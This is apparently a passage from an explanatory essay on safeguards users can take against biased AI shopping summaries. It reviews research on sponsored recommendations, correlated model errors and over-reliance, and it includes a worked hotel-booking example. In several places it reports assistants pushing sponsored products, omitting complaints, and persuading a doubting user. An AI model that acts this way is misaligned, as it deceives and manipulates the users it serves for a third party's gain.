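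The same paper found that the ads sold little. A visit from a ChatGPT ad brought American shops $0.89 on average, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a paid Google search ad. Of 87 advertisers that bought both, 73 made no sales through ChatGPT. Such advertisers might pay considerably more for a place in the answer itself, since in the bookshop experiment, assistants that argued for sponsored books sold far more of them than placement alone did. OpenAI would then have to weigh that income against the risk of losing users who found out about the payments.

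## What a user can do, and how well each safeguard is supported

Fear of losing customers only partly restrains companies, so a user who wants to choose well has to take some precautions herself. Researchers have tested few of these precautions on people. Several follow from the theory of selective display, and others are plausible habits that nobody seems to have tested.

### Reading some reviews before the summary

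A shopper can read some reviews and write down a provisional verdict before opening the summary. This takes five or ten minutes. Wang and colleagues found that summaries have about half as much influence on people who have already read reviews.

The experiment supports this habit only in part, because it did not measure whether people who read the reviews first chose better products. Reducing the summary's influence may not improve their choices if the summary is faithful.

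The shop may also have chosen which reviews come first. Wang and colleagues took their reviews from the top of Amazon's ranking, because shoppers would see those first. Among these, reviewers who gave high ratings called the camera "incredible", and those who gave low ratings told readers not to buy it. The shopper therefore has to pick the reviews herself, at random.

### How many reviews to read

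The chance that a random sample misses a fault is

Pr(miss) = (1 − f)^n

where f is the share of reviews that mention the fault and n is the number she reads. If 20 per cent of reviews mention noise, ten random reviews will all fail to mention it about 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10 = 0.107). To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one mention, she needs n to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f).

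| Share of reviews that mention the fault | Reviews needed for a 95% chance | Time at half a minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 7 minutes |
| 10% | 29 | 15 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 30 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 2½ hours |

Dividing 3 by the share gives a quick approximation. The figures assume there are many more reviews than she reads. If a hotel has only 100 reviews and five mention the fault, she needs to read only 45.

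To draw the sample, she can sort the reviews by date, note how many there are, and have her phone generate 14 random numbers between 1 and that total. With ten reviews to a page, number 137 is the seventh review on page 14. This is tedious on sites that load reviews as the reader scrolls. Reading the newest 14 is a reasonable substitute, because the site doesn't decide which reviews are newest. However, a hotel owner can fill the first page with new reviews from his friends.

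A hotel can have a problem that no review in the sample mentions. If none of 14 reviews mentions noise, up to about 19 per cent of all the reviews could still mention it. Small samples also give a poor estimate of how common a fault is. If two of ten reviews contain a complaint, the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

She could instead read only the one-star reviews, which would quickly show her what can go wrong but tell her little about how often it does. Searching the reviews for "noise" is even quicker, but it misses the guest who wrote that he couldn't sleep. None of these methods can recover complaints that the site has deleted or that guests never wrote. The arithmetic is sound if the sample is random, but no one has tested whether shoppers who sample this way make better choices.

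### Opening the cited source

Opening the source has better experimental support than most safeguards. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a mock assistant that was wrong half the time. They relied less on its wrong answers when those answers included clickable sources.

In a smaller study for the same paper, people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One question asked how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if each square holds twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant believed its answer until she checked the sources. Across all the tasks, people who checked sources caught a wrong answer seven times and still agreed with one four times.

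A reader can check a claim in a summary by finding the source passage that supports it, reading the text before and after, and looking for words that limit the claim to a certain place, period or group of people. This takes about one to three minutes. It can confirm what the summary includes, but it may not reveal what the summary leaves out, especially if the summariser also chose the source.

Links to sources may do harm when readers don't open them. In the think-aloud study, sources generally made people more confident, unless they noticed something wrong with the sources. In Pew's browsing records, people clicked a link in a search summary on only about one visit in a hundred, so many readers probably become more confident without checking the sources.

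Checking whether an answer contradicts itself is even quicker. In the larger experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 explanations for right answers did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. A contradiction is therefore a strong warning, but this check would have missed nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers.

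### Setting criteria in advance

Before opening a booking site, a traveller can list two or three features that a hotel's page must show, then reject any hotel whose page does not show them. This takes a few minutes. It applies the strategic user's rule from the model by Nair and colleagues, so its support is theoretical.

Participants in Jin and colleagues' disclosure experiment were credulous, which suggests that people need a written rule of this kind. The experiment gives no evidence that they would stick to one after seeing an attractive photograph.

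Under this rule, she will reject some good hotels for saying too little. Suppose eight of a town's 20 hotels are quiet, and five of those eight say so. She keeps those five and loses the other three, which hardly matters because she needs only one. If she were choosing between the only two surgeons in her area, rejecting one because of an incomplete web page could be a serious mistake. She should ring the surgeon's office and treat silence as failure only if nobody answers the question.

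A site can also exploit vague criteria. It can satisfy "sea view" with a photograph taken from the roof, so a user should write "sea view from the room". If she writes more criteria than the page has room to address, she will reject every option.

### Asking for evidence that a fault is absent

A noisy hotel can show the same balcony and view as a quiet one, so the traveller also has to name the fault she wants to avoid and look for a statement that would be false if the hotel had that fault. "Peaceful" is too vague, but "all bedrooms face the garden, and there is no bar on the street" is specific enough.

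This also follows from the theory, and nobody appears to have tested it on shoppers. It takes a minute if the page has the information. If not, the user has to call or email. The method depends on truthful answers, which a language model may not give. A model might describe a hotel as quiet just because the owner did. A written answer from the hotel is better, and a promise to refund guests who can't sleep is better still.

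A direct question is particularly useful for faults that few reviews mention. Asking a hotel when its lift last broke down takes much less time than reading 299 reviews. But a user can only ask about faults she has thought of, and reading randomly chosen reviews is a better way to find the others.

### Using past experience and keeping a record

When a summary looks untrustworthy and checking it is impractical, the user can ignore it and go by how similar choices turned out before. She might return to a hotel chain that has suited her, or skip a kind of product that usually disappoints. This takes almost no time. It is the rule the agnostic user follows. The site cannot manipulate her through a summary she ignores, but she also learns nothing when the summary is honest.

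The method is better as a last resort than as a habit. It fails if the chain has changed owners since her last stay, and it doesn't help with a decision she has never made before.

Past experience is more useful if she writes it down. For each purchase, she can record what the summary led her to expect, what happened, and whether the reviews had already mentioned any problem she ran into. Checking the reviews lets her tell whether the summary left out the problem or she was unlucky, as when a boiler breaks for the first time on the night she arrives.

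A record takes about a minute per purchase, but it grows slowly. After 12 purchases without an omission, the true rate of omissions could still be as high as 22 per cent. The record also covers only the things she bought, unless she adds omissions she finds while checking other items. The company may change its system, which would make old entries less relevant. No one has tested whether people who keep such a record choose better.

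### Comparing summarisers with different owners

A user can check a summary against a second one from a different system. If a booking site earns commission from a hotel, for example, the traveller can ask an assistant whose owner does not. This removes one reason both summaries might omit the same complaint, but they may still omit it because the two models learnt from similar text or relied on the same slanted description by the hotel's owner.

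Suppose each summariser has a 20 per cent chance of omitting the noise. The chance that both omit it is

Pr(both omit) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the chance for each one and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If the mistakes are independent (ρ = 0), both summaries omit the noise only 4 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.77, both omit it 16 per cent of the time, so the second summary adds very little protection.

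A correlation that high is realistic for some tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which are made by three separate companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 71 models that answered over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies, so switching to another company's model made little difference. More accurate models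 also agreed more often on wrong answers, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. If their biases had been independent, averaging their estimates would have cut the bias to just over a quarter of its size, but in the main test averaging did not reduce it at all.

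In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so on about 14 per cent of questions a model gave the right answer but was outvoted.

These studies used questions with definite answers, so they don't show how often two summarisers omit the same complaint. They do suggest that agreement between two models is weak reassurance, but that disagreement is a good reason to open the source. The traveller can ask each model for a list of complaints instead of a verdict, and investigate any complaint that appears on only one list. This takes a few minutes. A friend who has stayed at the hotel is a more independent check than a third model.

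### Asking for the strongest contrary evidence

The user can ask the summariser for the most serious complaints about a product, with a quotation and a date for each so she can look them up. This takes about a minute. The closest evidence comes from tests by Maier and colleagues, in which asking for a neutral comparison table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. The models in those tests had only a mild hint to promote the sponsor.

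A model with firmer instructions might give her a harmless complaint, such as slow service at breakfast, and leave out the nightclub. She is asking the same system that may have hidden the problem, so the request is most useful when she also looks for complaints herself.

Arguing with the assistant does not replace checking other sources. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes people who may have sensed that something was wrong with a model's answer but did not consult outside sources. One participant who disagreed with the model reported that "it convinced me".

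### Assistants that ask and assistants that tell

Some researchers want assistants to ask questions instead of supplying answers. A widely cited MIT Media Lab study is often taken as support, but its main finding concerns something else. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

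| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with just before using it | +21.3 points |
| Alone on new items after using it, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Alone at the start of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (could be due to chance) |

The chatbot clearly helped while people were using it, as expected, since the researchers had removed the six of 55 items that it got wrong. It is less clear whether it damaged people's own skill. The study had no group without a chatbot, so boredom or tiredness might explain the 15-point fall. Accuracy at the start of a session is a better measure of lasting skill, and its decline was small enough to be due to chance.

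Everyone in the study used the same chatbot, so the study also did not randomly assign people to a chatbot that asked questions or one that gave answers. A language model labelled the conversations for 21 strategies, and the researchers checked which strategies were correlated with higher accuracy on fake items. Guided questions were correlated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (−0.18) and higher accuracy afterwards (0.29). The first correlation could easily be due to chance, and the second was barely statistically significant. With 21 strategies and three points of measurement, about three of the 63 possible correlations would be significant by chance.

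These correlations also rest on few data points, since the percentages imply a total of 48, of which 40 involved guided questions. Some kinds of challenge looked unhelpful. Accuracy during the conversation was much lower when the chatbot played devil's advocate (a correlation of −0.56), but this happened in only six cases. Accuracy afterwards was also lower when people were asked how confident they were.

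In an interview in Conner-Simons's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Danry concludes that assistants that tell users things are more likely to foster reliance than assistants that ask them questions. He adds that asking is "very much a trade-off between speed and effort".

An earlier experiment provides better evidence for asking. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive issues were logically valid. Those who got questions from an AI system recognised flawed statements more often than those who got its explanations or no help. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* adds that the questions made people want to check other sources. The system was always correct, though, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an assistant asks leading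 questions to sell something.

A user can tell an assistant to ask her what matters to her before it recommends anything. This takes longer than getting an answer directly, and she still has to find the facts somewhere.

### Forced pauses and guided reflection

Designers can also add a "cognitive forcing function", a feature that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from checklists and "time-outs" in medicine and aviation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested such features on 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the five tasks contained deliberate errors.

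One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The first group accepted faulty work least often, and the second accepted it most often. The difference between them was significant, but no group differed significantly from the one that did neither exercise.

Ghosh and colleagues also report a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks. In it, the odds of correct feedback were less than half as high for people who looked for assumptions as for people who did neither exercise. This contradicts the simple averages, in which the assumptions group was the most accurate, and makes the result harder to interpret. Participants also considered the changed-step question more helpful, although it had the worse results, so their sense of what helped them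 was a poor guide.

Earlier work by Buçinca and others was more encouraging. According to Ghosh and colleagues, it found that forcing people to think about an AI suggestion reduced over-reliance more than giving them explanations did. But people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating, so they are less likely to use them voluntarily.

Reflecting with an assistant can go wrong if the assistant pushes for a decision. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI agent that guided people in thinking about their plans. The participants it asked most often to decide ended up with the most doubts. But the agent asked again whenever people hesitated, so those it asked most may have been more doubtful to begin with. Another group answered the same questions in a journal without harm, which is still some reason to reflect on paper instead.

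Pausing is not a safeguard by itself. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance*, only people who relied heavily on the model took a long pause before writing to it, although there were just nine of them. What someone does during the pause probably matters more than its length. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a guide for designers, warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and recommends testing them with the system's users.

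### Popular safeguards with weak support

Labels require nothing of the user, but the evidence that they protect her is poor. Neither the AI label in the experiment on accident memories nor the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues gave people significant protection. A user can still learn from a label that a company has paid for something, but knowing this may not keep her from being influenced.

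Asking for accuracy is just as easy, but it made most models exaggerate more often in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests.

Asking the assistant to explain itself has a similar problem, because explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* made people more likely to agree with the assistant whether it was right or wrong. When it was right and gave no sources, an explanation raised agreement from 67 to 78 per cent. Checking an explanation for contradictions is useful, but a convincing explanation is not evidence that the answer is right.

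### One booking from start to finish

Suppose a traveller wants a week by the sea for about $1,400. She sleeps lightly and would pay $500 to avoid a week next to a nightclub. She values her time at $20 an hour. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the site's summary hides a noise problem that a fifth of the reviews mention.

Reading 14 random reviews would take $2.33 worth of her time and save her about $96 on average (0.2 × 0.956 × $500), so she should read them. If she were booking one night before an early flight and would pay only $10 to avoid the noise, the same check would save her $1.91 on average, less than the $2.33, so she should just read the summary and book.

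For the week by the sea, she first writes her requirements on paper. She wants a balcony, a sea view from the room, and a specific statement about noise at night. On the site, nine hotels show the balcony and the view, and three of those also have a statement about noise. She drops the other six, although some of them are probably quiet.

She then reads 14 random reviews of each of the three hotels, which takes 21 minutes. Nobody complains about noise at the first. At the second, three guests mention a nightclub next door, even though the hotel's page truthfully lists soundproof windows. At the third, one guest mentions a noisy lift. She writes down the first hotel as her provisional choice and only then reads the site's summaries. The second hotel's summary praises the beach bar and leaves out the nightclub.

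Next, she asks an assistant whose owner earns nothing from the booking to list the worst complaints about the first hotel, with links. It mentions building work across the road, which did not come up in the reviews she read. She opens the link and finds a council notice from the previous autumn that gave March as the end date. Building work often runs late, so she emails the hotel to ask whether it has finished.

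The hotel replies that the builders left in April, and she books a room at a cancellable rate. If it had not replied, she would have treated the silence as a failure and returned to the guesthouse where she slept well two years ago. The whole process takes about 45 minutes, or $15 of her time. She records that the site's summary of the second hotel left out the nightclub, and after the holiday she adds whether the first hotel was quiet.
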